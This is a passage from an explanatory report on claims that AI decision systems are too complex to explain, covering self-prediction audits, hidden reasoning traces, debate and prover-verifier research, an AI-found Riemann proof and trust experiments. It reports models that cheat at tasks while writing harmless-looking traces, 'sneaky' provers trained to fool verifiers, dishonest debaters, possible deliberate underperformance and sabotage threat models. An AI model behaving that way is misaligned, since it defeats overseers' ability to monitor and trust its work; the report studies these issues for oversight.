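| Li and colleagues | Predict Qwen3-8B's answer without a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Mayne and colleagues (2026) | Explain GPT-5 models' answers (improvement score) | 35.9% | 31.7% |
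| Karvonen and colleagues | Predict whether an edit changes the model's behaviour | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The largest advantages appear in narrow tasks with short answers. The advantage is small or absent in the two studies closest to explaining a real decision. A bank's model may produce a useful explanation, but the bank has little reason to assume that it draws on special access to the model's reasoning. The same applies to output stating that no explanation is possible.

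### When models plead inability

There is little direct evidence about models' claims that their reasoning is too complex to explain. The models in the experiments above were asked for reasons, so the results show little about how often models decline to give any, or whether they are right when they do.

In Lee's study, GPT-5.6 Sol refused to match the exam answers to their writers in 15 sessions, and in some of them the model said that nobody can reliably infer age or gender from an anonymous text. Yet when it attempted the task without background information, it was right 63 percent of the time, almost twice the rate of guessing. The refusals may still have been sensible, because 63 percent is not reliable. But 12 of the 15 came when the prompt mentioned a community-college exam, even though the texts were the same. The wording of the request therefore affected whether the model said the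 task was impossible. A model's claim that its reasoning is too complex to explain could vary in the same way, and repeating the question in different words would be a simple first check.

Developers can also teach a model what to say about itself. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), a study of trained denial in 115 models, starts from the premise that if models have some real access to their own states, training can distort what they report. The paper is about consciousness, but the premise also applies to reports about reasoning. A company could train a model to say that it has no insight into its decisions, perhaps out of caution after seeing it invent reasons. The model would then say so whether or not it was true in a particular case. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, instead calls for reasoning that reflects what really underlies the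 model's behaviour, but this general aim does not settle what the model should say when it cannot tell what that is.

### Hidden and unreadable reasoning traces

Users often cannot compare a model's explanation with its reasoning trace, because several companies show only a summary of the trace. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it cited user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to monitor the traces as reasons for hiding them. OpenAI argued that a trace is useful for monitoring only if the company does not train it to look acceptable, and it did not want to show users the unpolished traces. Anthropic began summarising long traces with its Claude 4 models in May 2025, and lists preventing misuse as a reason in its documentation.

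These companies did not say that the traces were too complex to read. A bank that rents such a model may truthfully say that it cannot see the full reasoning, but that is because the vendor withholds it. The bank sees only a summary of the trace, and the trace itself may not accurately reflect the model's reasoning.

Some evidence supports OpenAI's argument about training. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reviews experiments in which developers penalised bad reasoning in traces, and the models kept cheating at their tasks while producing traces that looked harmless. It also cites work in which models struggled to evade monitoring on tasks they could not do without a trace. Traces are therefore most informative when a model has to work through a hard problem in writing.

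The steps a model writes may not lead to its answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* finds in its own experiments on grade-school mathematics that correct answers often come with invalid traces, especially on harder problems. A reader cannot see how such a trace supports its conclusion because the written argument is wrong, not because it is too deep to follow.

Other traces are hard to read. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that R1-Zero, a model it had trained only by rewarding correct results, mixed languages and wrote poorly readable traces. For its successor, R1, the company added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the traces more readable but performance slightly worse.

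In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose studied 14 reasoning models and found that many wrote partly illegible reasoning traces followed by clear answers. The traces were less legible on harder questions. When Jose made a model answer using only the legible parts of its trace, its accuracy fell by 53 percent, so the illegible parts contributed to its answers. This is some of the best evidence that a model's reasoning can be too complex to explain. But when the same model attempted a question repeatedly, its less legible attempts were no more accurate than the others, so it could apparently have reached the same answers in legible text.

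### Checking a model's plea

Suppose the bank's model reads an applicant's form and covering letter, refuses the loan, and states that its reasons are too complex to explain. An auditor can test that claim without seeing a reasoning trace by asking the model to predict its own answers to changed inputs.

The auditor edits the application in many ways, such as removing the missed payments, deleting a sentence about a career break, or changing the applicant's name. The auditor gives each version to the model several times, each time in a new conversation so that its earlier answers cannot influence it. The auditor then picks 20 edits that reversed the decision and 20 that did not, returns to the original conversation, and asks the model whether each edit would have changed its decision.

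Guessing would give about 20 correct answers out of 40, with a standard deviation of about 3. If the model gets 33 right, luck is very unlikely to explain it. In that case, the model can identify what mattered to its decision, and the claim that its reasoning was too complex to explain was false as an answer to the applicant's question about the main reasons. The auditor should also ask a different model the same 40 questions. If that model also gets 33 right, the reasons were plain enough for an outsider, including the bank, to work out.

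A score of 22 would be only weak evidence that the model's reasoning is too complex to explain. The model may need training to report its reasoning, as Qwen did, or it may be answering badly on purpose. Even if it cannot explain its decision, the auditor now has a list of 20 changes that would have reversed the decision, which may be all the applicant needs.

Karvonen and colleagues used such a list to investigate a mistake by the model Gemma-3-27B. In 26 of 30 responses, the model misdescribed a short piece of code, giving the wrong range for the random numbers the code produced. The code named two of its values "max" and "min", although "max" was not the highest number it could produce. When the researchers renamed the values "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses. An AI agent carried out the investigations, which cost about one to two dollars each.

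The team also gave other AI models three tools for reading activations, including the natural language autoencoders that turn them into English. None of the tools made the models better at predicting which edits would matter. Running the edited versions is therefore the more dependable check, and it requires only permission to use the model. It will work less well on some behaviour, because small changes in wording can alter a response for no apparent reason. If the model fails to predict its own answers, the auditor can ask the vendor to train a copy on examples of such predictions and then repeat the test with new edits.

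## What theory says about reasoning that people cannot follow

If neither a bank's analysts nor its model can explain why the model refused someone credit, there may be an explanation that nobody has found, or there may be none. Mathematicians can prove that most conceivable decision rules have no short description, but this is weaker evidence about credit models than it seems.

### Counting rules and descriptions

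Suppose a lender asks ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant has missed a payment. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers. A decision rule assigns "lend" or "refuse" to each set, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules.

Now count the explanations. Anyone can write an explanation as a string of zeros and ones, called bits, which is how a computer stores text. There are two strings of one bit, four of two bits and so on, which makes fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings shorter than 1,000 bits. Each string can describe at most one rule. The share of rules with such a short description is therefore less than

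2¹⁰⁰⁰ ÷ 2¹⁰²⁴ = 1 ÷ 2²⁴,

or fewer than one rule in 16 million. A plain list of all 1,024 decisions takes 1,024 bits, so almost no rule has an explanation much shorter than the list. With ten questions the list would fit on a page or two, but with 30 it would have more than a billion entries. A cleverer notation wouldn't help, because every notation has the same shortage of short strings. Nor would settling for an approximation. Even if an explanation has to match only 90 percent of the 1,024 decisions, fewer than one rule in a trillion has one shorter than 500 bits.

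But a typical rule of this kind resembles the results of 1,024 coin tosses. Two applicants who differ in a single answer get unrelated decisions, and no training procedure could learn the rule, because past cases would contain no information about new ones. If a bank's model predicts repayment well for borrowers it was not trained on, it must have captured part of a pattern in repayment. A pattern can have a good short approximation, as the comparisons with simpler models showed for several kinds of data.

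Even when behaviour follows a pattern, a full description of it may be too long for people to read. A language model's weights describe its behaviour far more briefly than a list of its responses to every possible text would, but there are still billions of weights.

An analyst can answer what-if questions about one applicant even when the rule is random. Changing any one of a refused applicant's ten answers has an even chance of reversing the refusal, so the chance that no single change would do so is only one in 1,024. The analyst could nearly always name a change that would truly have got her the loan, but this would reveal nothing about the next applicant.

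No computer program can find the length of the shortest description of every object it is given, a result that grew out of Andrei Kolmogorov's work in the 1960s. A bank that says no short explanation exists will therefore usually be unable to prove it, even if it is right, while a critic can refute the bank by producing a short explanation.

### What philosophers mean by opacity

Paul Humphreys defined opacity in terms of what a particular person knows at a particular time. He also defined a stronger kind, essential opacity, in which human nature makes it impossible for people to know everything that bears on a process's result. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, which perform more steps than anyone could follow in a lifetime. By this standard, even a program that nobody finds mysterious, such as one that adds up the wages of a million employees, is arguably opaque.

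Claus Beisbart objected in *Opacity Thought Through* (2021) that such definitions are too narrow, because the number of steps is only one source of difficulty. A person could follow every step and still not understand why the method produced its result. Beisbart proposed that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its results arise. On this view opacity is a matter of degree, so it is fair to ask an operator who calls a model opaque how much work an explanation would take.

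Juan Durán and Nico Formanek focused on justification instead. Under their 2018 definition, which Müller quotes, a process is opaque to someone who can neither access nor survey the steps of its justification. They argued that people can still have good reason to trust an opaque process if it is reliable, for example because its results have matched known cases. Like Kroll's argument from testing, this can justify a bank's model in general but not a particular refusal.

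Müller uses the term "deep opacity" for the problem of knowing what someone might one day learn from a set of data, which is different from the Claim that a system's reasoning is too complex to explain. A hospital that publishes anonymous records can't know whether a future method, or a second set of data, will let somebody identify the patients. Even a perfect expert couldn't rule this out, so a patient can't give fully informed consent to publication. Deep opacity doesn't prevent a bank from explaining a decision it has already made, because the model and the data it used are fixed.

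### Checking without understanding

Checking an answer can be much easier than understanding where it came from. Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend tells her that one is red and the other green. She hides them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. She repeats this 20 times. If the balls are identical, the friend can only guess, and the chance of getting every answer right is about one in a million. If all 20 answers are correct, she can be confident that the balls differ, but she still has no idea what the difference looks like.

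Computer scientists call this kind of exchange an interactive proof. A checker with little computing power asks a much more powerful prover random questions, which make it very likely that the checker will catch a lie. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that interactive proofs can check the answer to any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, including problems that might take longer than the age of the universe to solve.

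*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a related method for questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI systems each give an answer and take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Developers train both systems to win. The proposal depends on the assumption that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

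One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose a system called Alice claims that there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. The judge can test whether a single number is prime but has no time to test them all. Alice has to split her total, so she says that 95 of the primes are below 500 and 74 are above. Her opponent, Bob, points to the second figure, which should be 73. Alice then splits that range, Bob again picks the false half, and after about ten rounds they disagree about one number, which the judge tests. A count up to a trillion would need only about 40 rounds.

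The judge catches the lie after seeing only one path through the argument. In theory, if both debaters always make the best possible statements, debates can settle the same class of problems as interactive proofs. Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which a program had to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent when competing systems chose the pixels. Unlike statements in an ordinary debate, though, the pixels could not be false.

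Bob also has to know which half of the count is wrong. The original theory gave the debaters unlimited computing power, so he could work this out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates that an honest system can win in a manageable number of steps, even against a dishonest one that uses vastly more. But a person has to be able to judge those steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation that is short for an AI system can become impossibly long when spelled out in such steps.

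### Flaws that nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate with human debaters and judges, partly on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could find the error. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody has published the factors, but a quick test proves that they exist. A dishonest debater denying this chooses a number X and makes two claims: RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X, and it has none above X. At least one claim must be false. But an honest debater who could always tell which one could find a factor by trying different values of X, and nobody is known to be able to factor RSA-2048.

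Barnes and Christiano do not think this argument would fool a judge, because the judge could learn that finding factors is much harder than testing whether they exist. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart from honest ones. A debater builds one by repeatedly picking a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong. After many repetitions, the debater has either reached the truth or collected enough false claims to support almost anything.

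Spot checks are unlikely to find a single error in a long argument. If one step out of a million is wrong, a judge who checks 100 random steps has a one in 10,000 chance of finding it. But if the conclusion can be false only when at least a tenth of the steps are wrong, the same checks would almost certainly find an error whenever the conclusion is false. People can therefore rely on an argument if its conclusion would still hold despite a few errors, or if it is short enough to check completely.

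Barnes and Christiano provide some of the best theoretical support for the claim that an AI system's reasoning can be too complex to explain. They argue that experts are often justified in being 90 percent confident of an answer even when they could not, in a reasonable time, write out an argument whose every step a layperson could verify. The experts rely on concepts and experience that the layperson lacks. An AI system could likewise be right without being able to give such an argument. But a dishonest system could make the same claim, and the judge would see much the same thing in both cases: a huge argument in which every step checked so far looks correct.

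#### Estimating instead of finding the error

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a form of debate in which the critic does not have to find the error. One system, the prover, still splits the question into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true. The prover then picks one claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the next round is about that claim.

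In a simplified example, a dishonest prover presents an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator gives each step a 99.9 percent chance of being true. Multiplied together, these estimates give only a 37 percent chance that the whole argument is correct. To defend the argument, the prover would have to name a step whose estimate is clearly wrong, but the prover can't do this without knowing which step is false.

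The guarantee that an honest system can win holds only if the system has about as much computing power as its opponent and its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates do not change the conclusion. Suppose an honest prover presents 1,000 true steps, all of which have to hold, and the estimator again gives each a 99.9 percent chance of being correct. Proving one step correct barely raises the estimated chance that they all hold, so the true conclusion still looks doubtful. The method therefore protects a judge from bad arguments better than it helps an honest system win with a correct but unstable one.

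Trained systems may not behave as the theory requires. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to keep an AI research agent from sabotaging its work. The developer would need evidence that skill at debate makes the agent mostly honest, that the agent stays honest in use, and that its work can tolerate some errors. The paper also identifies open research problems.

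#### Training models to write solutions people can check

Developers can also train a model to make its work easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted and a "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that it accepted, and repeated the process over several rounds.

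The helpful prover became more accurate. Although no person had taken part in the training, people working under time pressure became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. A model that learns to satisfy a checker can therefore become clearer or more deceptive, depending on what its developer rewards.

A model trained only to get the right answer solved more problems than one trained to be clear as well, but its solutions were harder to check. The team called the accuracy lost by training for clarity a legibility tax. When a vendor says that its model's written reasoning is too hard to follow, the cause may be that the vendor trained the model for accuracy alone. Whether clearer reasoning is worth the lost accuracy depends on the task, as it does when a lender considers a simpler credit model.

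### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 mathematicians received a proof that they could check completely before anyone understood it. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns a function closely connected with how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the points where the function equals zero lie on one line.

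On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. It came without a written paper and consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day.

The certification followed four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published on 12 November, eight days before the proof's release. The communities confirmed that Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, stated the hypothesis correctly, that the code compiled, and that it proved exactly that statement. They then had several independently written programs check the proof. One took less than 28 minutes and another just over three minutes, according to *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), from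 the Chinese outlet 新智元. None of these checks required anyone to know why the proof works.

People have been slower to understand the Riemann proof. On the day of the release, Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people understood them (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A readable proof about idealised fluids was the best understood, and the Riemann proof the least. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected it to take years to extract the proof's ideas.

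#### How long the proof had to be

Alpöge had explained the lack of a paper by saying that the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Three days later he admitted the figure was a joke, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The real length was about 60,000 pages, and he bet most of it was unnecessary.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the shorter proof passed all his checks the next day. Using the original 17 million lines as a measure of how complex the proof had to be would therefore have overstated it by a factor of more than 200. The minimum could be lower still, since a shorter proof shows only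 that its own length is sufficient.

Length is also a poor measure of how hard a text is to read. Sernau's team posted a second edition meant to be readable, and it is about four times as long as the compact one. Human accounts of the proof are much shorter than either edition, but they leave parts of it unproved.

| Account of the proof | Date in 2026 | Length | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
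| Alpöge's Lean code | 20 November | 17 million lines | Nothing |
| Rubinstein's guide, second draft | 22 November | 265 pages | Thirteen hypotheses behind the main inequality |
| Sernau's readable edition | 25 November | 300,000 lines | Nothing |
| Sernau's compact edition | 25 November | 76,000 lines | Nothing |
| Holtz's derivation | 2 December | A short paper | A key arithmetic bound |

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into 14 components and summarises it in three steps. The first uses number theory to bound the size of certain sums over the primes. The second shows that a zero of the zeta function on one side of the critical line would violate that bound. The third uses the function's symmetry to rule out zeros on the other side. A mathematician can follow this outline and still be unable to prove the first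 step, where most of the difficulty lies. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) also gives a short route to the result but does not derive the arithmetic bound it needs.

So within two weeks, people had useful explanations of a proof they could not fully follow. They may learn much more of it, as chess grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's ideas. But the effort was exceptional, and a rejected loan applicant cannot expect the same attention. Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture about the proof in Cambridge on 1 December, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

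#### What a machine check leaves open

A Lean check shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that the check does not show that the formal statement means what its author thinks it means. This was less of a risk for the Riemann hypothesis because experts had vetted the formal wording before the proof appeared.

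A written explanation can also differ from the proof that a computer checked. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about OpenAI's result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. The paper shows that the computer-checked Lean proof does not correspond to the written proof released with it. The check therefore supports the theorem but does not establish whether the written argument is sound. Similarly, a language model can give a correct answer but explain it with steps it did not take.

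For a loan decision, the larger obstacle is that there is often no exact statement to check. Nobody can prove that an applicant would have defaulted, and a computer cannot verify that a refusal was fair until people agree on what fairness requires. Some narrower properties can be stated exactly. For example, if the model is small enough, an analyst could prove that a higher income never raises the estimated risk, all else being equal. That proof would cover every possible applicant, but it would not show why the bank rejected a particular applicant.

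### Why mathematicians still want explanations

Mathematicians have objected to correct answers that come without understanding. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They said AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks.

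Tao (2026) gave an example in a post on 3 September. Proving whether the Navier-Stokes equations always have smooth solutions would hardly change weather forecasting, which already works well without one. The problem is valuable largely because work on it can produce methods for later research, and Tao feared that a mainly AI-generated solution could spoil it for that purpose. This is a reason to want an explanation even when nobody doubts the result. A bank has a similar reason if it wants to learn why some customers default, and not only which ones.

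STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allows authors to use AI but now requires every submission to include a video in which an author explains the work. The 2027 program committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) states that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference also limits each author to five submissions and makes them public under the authors' names. Even so, its public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, compared with about 800 for the two previous editions.

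The video requirement tests whether a paper's authors understand it, which a machine-checked proof cannot show even when it establishes that the paper is correct. The test is imperfect because an author could rehearse a script that an AI system wrote. Unexpected questions would be harder to prepare for, and a regulator could ask the same kind of questions of a bank employee who says they understand the bank's model.

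## How people respond when told that a system is too complex

A bank gains nothing by calling its model too complex to explain if the applicant keeps asking for an explanation. Whether she keeps asking depends on what she expects of an algorithm and how closely she examines the reasons she gets. Researchers have tested both factors, but mostly with people who were using an algorithm's advice rather than people an algorithm had turned down.

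### Advice from simple and complex algorithms

People do not seem to hold complexity against an algorithm. Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021), in *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, asked 509 online workers to forecast demand for ten products from charts of past demand. Each participant made a forecast, saw an algorithm's forecast, and could then revise their own. The algorithm's forecasts were the same for everyone, but its description varied across three groups. The researchers told the first group nothing about the algorithm, told the second that it averaged the last ten periods, which was the best possible method for these data, and told the third that it was a neural network and showed them the calculations.

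The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (first forecast − final forecast) ÷ (first forecast − algorithm's forecast).

Someone who forecasts 800, sees advice of 1,000 and settles on 900 gives the advice a weight of 50 percent.

| What participants learned about the algorithm | Average weight on its advice | Average error of their final forecasts |
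|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.3% | 111 units |
| It takes an average | 36.5% | 135 units |
| It is a neural network | 55.6% | 107 units |

The algorithm's average error was 66 units, so all three groups would have done better by copying it. The group that knew the simple method did worst because it ignored more of the algorithm's good advice. Participants who thought the algorithm was more complex than the task required followed it about as much as those who thought its complexity was appropriate.

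The published version, *The risk of algorithm transparency* (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, 2022), adds a second experiment. This time the researchers told everyone beforehand that demand fluctuated around a constant level, which makes averaging an obviously sensible method. The three groups then gave the algorithm's advice similar weight, although individuals who still found the algorithm too simple discounted its advice.

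These results suggest that an operator's own staff may follow a points table less once they have seen it, which would be a reason to hide the table besides the commercial one that Rudin gave. The results are weaker evidence about complexity claims, because the third group received an explanation of the neural network and nobody in the experiment asked for an explanation and was told that there was none.

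### Explanations with nothing in them

An operator seldom has to refuse outright to explain a system, because it can give a reason that conveys nothing. In a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first. When she had five pages, 60 percent agreed if she gave no reason and 94 percent if she said she was in a rush. If she said she had to make copies, which was obvious, 93 percent agreed. People were less willing to accept an empty reason when the favour was larger.

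In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried the same idea with a diet app. Thirty participants chose meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. None of the ten people who got no explanation chose it. Four of the ten who were told that the recommendation would work best because the algorithm had calculated it chose the salad, as did four of the ten who got a fuller explanation. Groups of ten are too small to prove much, but the empty explanation resembles a bank telling an applicant only that the system has decided.

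A larger experiment measured both how satisfied people were with explanations and whether they learned from them. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, had 189 Americans practise choosing the best age to start claiming Social Security, the public pension. After each of ten practice cases, one group read an explanation of why a certain age was best, a second read a text that added no information, and a third read nothing. The first two groups were equally satisfied with their explanations. In ten further cases without help, the first group made smaller errors than the second. The second group did no better than the third.

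A bank that asks customers whether they are happy with its explanations will learn little about how good the explanations are. It would learn more by asking them which changes to their application would have reversed the decision, then running the model to check their answers.

Experts can also accept a misleading explanation. In *How do I fool you?* (2019), 41 domain experts judged a model that relied on race and gender. Those who saw how it worked found it untrustworthy, but those who saw only an explanation that left out race and gender were very likely to trust it.

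People do not accept every explanation, however. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) reports an experiment in which adding an explanation never raised participants' reported trust, and no explanation made them trust a very inaccurate system. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, by Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and fewer followed the AI's answer when it came with a bogus explanation.

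Most people have their own opinion of a picture or a song, but few know the best age to claim a pension. Empty explanations may work best on people who have no other way to judge the answer. Most loan applicants are in that position, although they have more at stake than someone waiting to use a photocopier.

### Judging people and machines differently

When asked directly, people say that algorithms should explain their decisions, and more fully than humans should. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi et al., 2022) tested this in three experiments of about 200 people each. Half the participants read about a decision by a human expert, and half read about the same decision by an algorithm. They then rated how fully the decision-maker should have to explain it, from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.8 for an algorithm that assessed a car thief's risk of reoffending and 5.2 for a judge who did so.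 The gap was wider for screening job applicants (5.7 against 4.7) and narrower for reading medical scans (5.8 against 5.4).

One reason is that people overestimate how well they understand other people. In another of Bonezzi's experiments, 400 participants rated their understanding of how a judge or an algorithm predicts reoffending. Half had been told that ordinary people are good at such predictions, and they rated their understanding of the judge at 4.6 out of 7 and of the algorithm at 4.0. After trying to write down the process step by step, they rated both at just over 3.2. Participants who had been told that ordinary people are bad at these predictions did not claim to understand the judge better than the algorithm, even before the writing task. Bonezzi and colleagues infer that people imagine how they would decide and assume that a judge does the same.

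Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found a similar illusion about doctors in five experiments with 2,699 participants. The illusion made people more reluctant to use a medical algorithm. The researchers then ran two online advertisements for a skin cancer app, which appeared 14,013 times. In one, they wrote only that the algorithm checks for cancerous moles. In the other, they added that it compares a mole's shape, size and colour with those of cancerous ones. The click rate was 3.3 percent for the first advertisement and 6.4 percent for the second.

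This seems to conflict with the forecasting experiment, in which a one-line explanation made people follow the algorithm less. Perhaps comparing moles sounds like what a doctor would do, while taking an average sounds like too little work. Either way, an operator that says its system is too complex to explain risks losing customers who want to know more, and a vague explanation would probably deflect their questions better.

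### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments with 3,800 people that bear on whether an official checking a model's decisions would do better after seeing how it works. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Its predictions were the same for everyone, but only some participants could see its formula.

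The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, which produced absurd prices for unusual homes. The model predicted $1.5 million for a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who saw the formula could work out that the bathrooms accounted for more than $1 million of this, yet they stayed closer to the model's price than participants who did not see it, and so corrected its mistake less. People who saw a formula with only two inputs were better at guessing the model's predictions, but this did not help them notice when it was wrong.

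The effect appeared again in the second experiment but not in the third, in which people made their own estimates before they saw the model. In the fourth, it disappeared when people saw a message that an apartment was unusual. The researchers suspect the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself. A benefits agency could apply both findings by having caseworkers record their own assessment first and by flagging unusual cases.

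Explanations written by language models can make people more likely to accept an AI system's errors. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in 12 photographs. An AI system classified each photograph and got ten right. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence level, while others also saw a plain-language explanation written by GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model.

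When the system was right, its advice raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points without the written explanation and by 13.4 points with it. When the system was wrong, its advice lowered accuracy by 14.6 points without the explanation and by 21.1 points with it. The explanation therefore added 4.8 points to the gain from correct advice and 6.5 points to the loss from wrong advice. With those figures, explanations improve average accuracy whenever the system is right more than about 58 percent of the time. But they leave the people whose moles the system misjudges worse off, however accurate it is overall.

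Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors on a harder task, naming skin diseases from photographs. The experienced doctors benefited from the system with written explanations whether or not its suggestion was right. Because the tasks differed, training may not be the only reason they did better than the public. People in both groups did worse on cases the system got wrong if they saw its suggestion before making their own diagnosis, which is consistent with the third apartment experiment.

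### The argument for testing instead of explaining

Perhaps the law should demand something other than explanations if they can satisfy people without informing them and even make errors harder to catch. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine already does. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still give lithium for bipolar disorder without fully understanding why it helps. Trials have also shown that some treatments with a convincing rationale were useless or harmful. London concluded that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, careful tests of a system's accuracy protect patients better than an explanation does.

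Also in 2019, John Zerilli and colleagues added that people hold machines to a stricter standard than human decision-makers. Like Doshi-Velez and colleagues, they argued that an AI system should have to give the kind of reasons the law accepts from a judge, stated in terms of facts and aims, but should not have to explain its inner mechanism.

Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that stricter standards for more accurate algorithms may harm society, but their experiments measured what people demand and think they understand, and did not test whether any algorithm outperformed a judge. Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable*, replies that the qualifier "yet more accurate" is important, because clear evidence of accuracy in hiring, healthcare and sentencing would do more to persuade a sceptical public.

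Even within medicine, writers disagree about how far London's argument extends. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, finds a compelling case against unexplainable systems that act on their own, but not against all unexplainable medical systems. *The Allure of Simplicity* recommends interpretable models, arguing that opacity makes it harder to know whether a model will work in a new setting and harder for clinicians to combine its output with their own judgement. The apartment experiments weaken the second point, since people who could see a simple formula were no better at combining it with their own judgement.

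#### Grounds to contest one decision

A person harmed by a wrong decision needs grounds to contest it, as European law recognises, and a system's average accuracy does not give them any. London's argument has the same gap as Kroll's, because a good test result does not identify the applicants the model got wrong. A doctor can also watch whether lithium helps a patient and stop prescribing it if it does not, but a bank has no such check on the applicants it refuses.

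This reply is compatible with the apartment experiments, in which seeing the formula did not help people find mistakes. Those participants knew nothing about the apartments beyond what the model's designers had shown them. An applicant, however, knows whether she missed two payments, and naming those payments tells her which record to check. The pension experiment also showed that people can use a good explanation to make better decisions. Together, these results favour giving her the main reasons over giving her the whole model.

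The studies of empty explanations point to a weakness in relying on applicants to complain. If a vague reason satisfies an applicant as much as a real one, she may never use her right to contest the decision. Somebody other than the applicant has to check whether the reasons are accurate and specific.

#### Questioning the person responsible

Human officials can be wrong about their own reasons, but others can question them and hold them responsible. A lawyer can show a caseworker an overlooked document and ask her to reconsider. An appeal court can overturn a judge's ruling if the written reasons don't support it, whether or not those reasons describe what went on in the judge's mind.

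Bonezzi's results suggest that people's comfort with human decisions rests partly on an illusion of understanding, since participants could explain a judge's method no better than an algorithm's. In another experiment, 300 people imagined failing a video interview. They rated their trust in the decision at 4.1 out of 7 if a recruiter had made it and 2.9 if an algorithm had. Differences in how well they felt they understood the process accounted for a little over a third of that gap. Responsibility may account for some of the rest, but the researchers didn't test this.

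Officials are still involved when an agency uses an algorithm. Idaho's administrators could not explain the budget cuts, but their testimony revealed how poor the data were. The reply therefore more clearly supports making someone at the bank answer for the model than requiring any particular kind of explanation.

There are also reasons to demand more of a machine than of a judge. A flaw in one model can affect everyone it assesses, as happened to hundreds of people in Arkansas. And an analyst can rerun a model with one fact changed, whereas a judge can only guess how they would have ruled, so a stricter standard may be fair for the machine simply because it is easier for a machine to meet.

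### Judges, regulators and caseworkers

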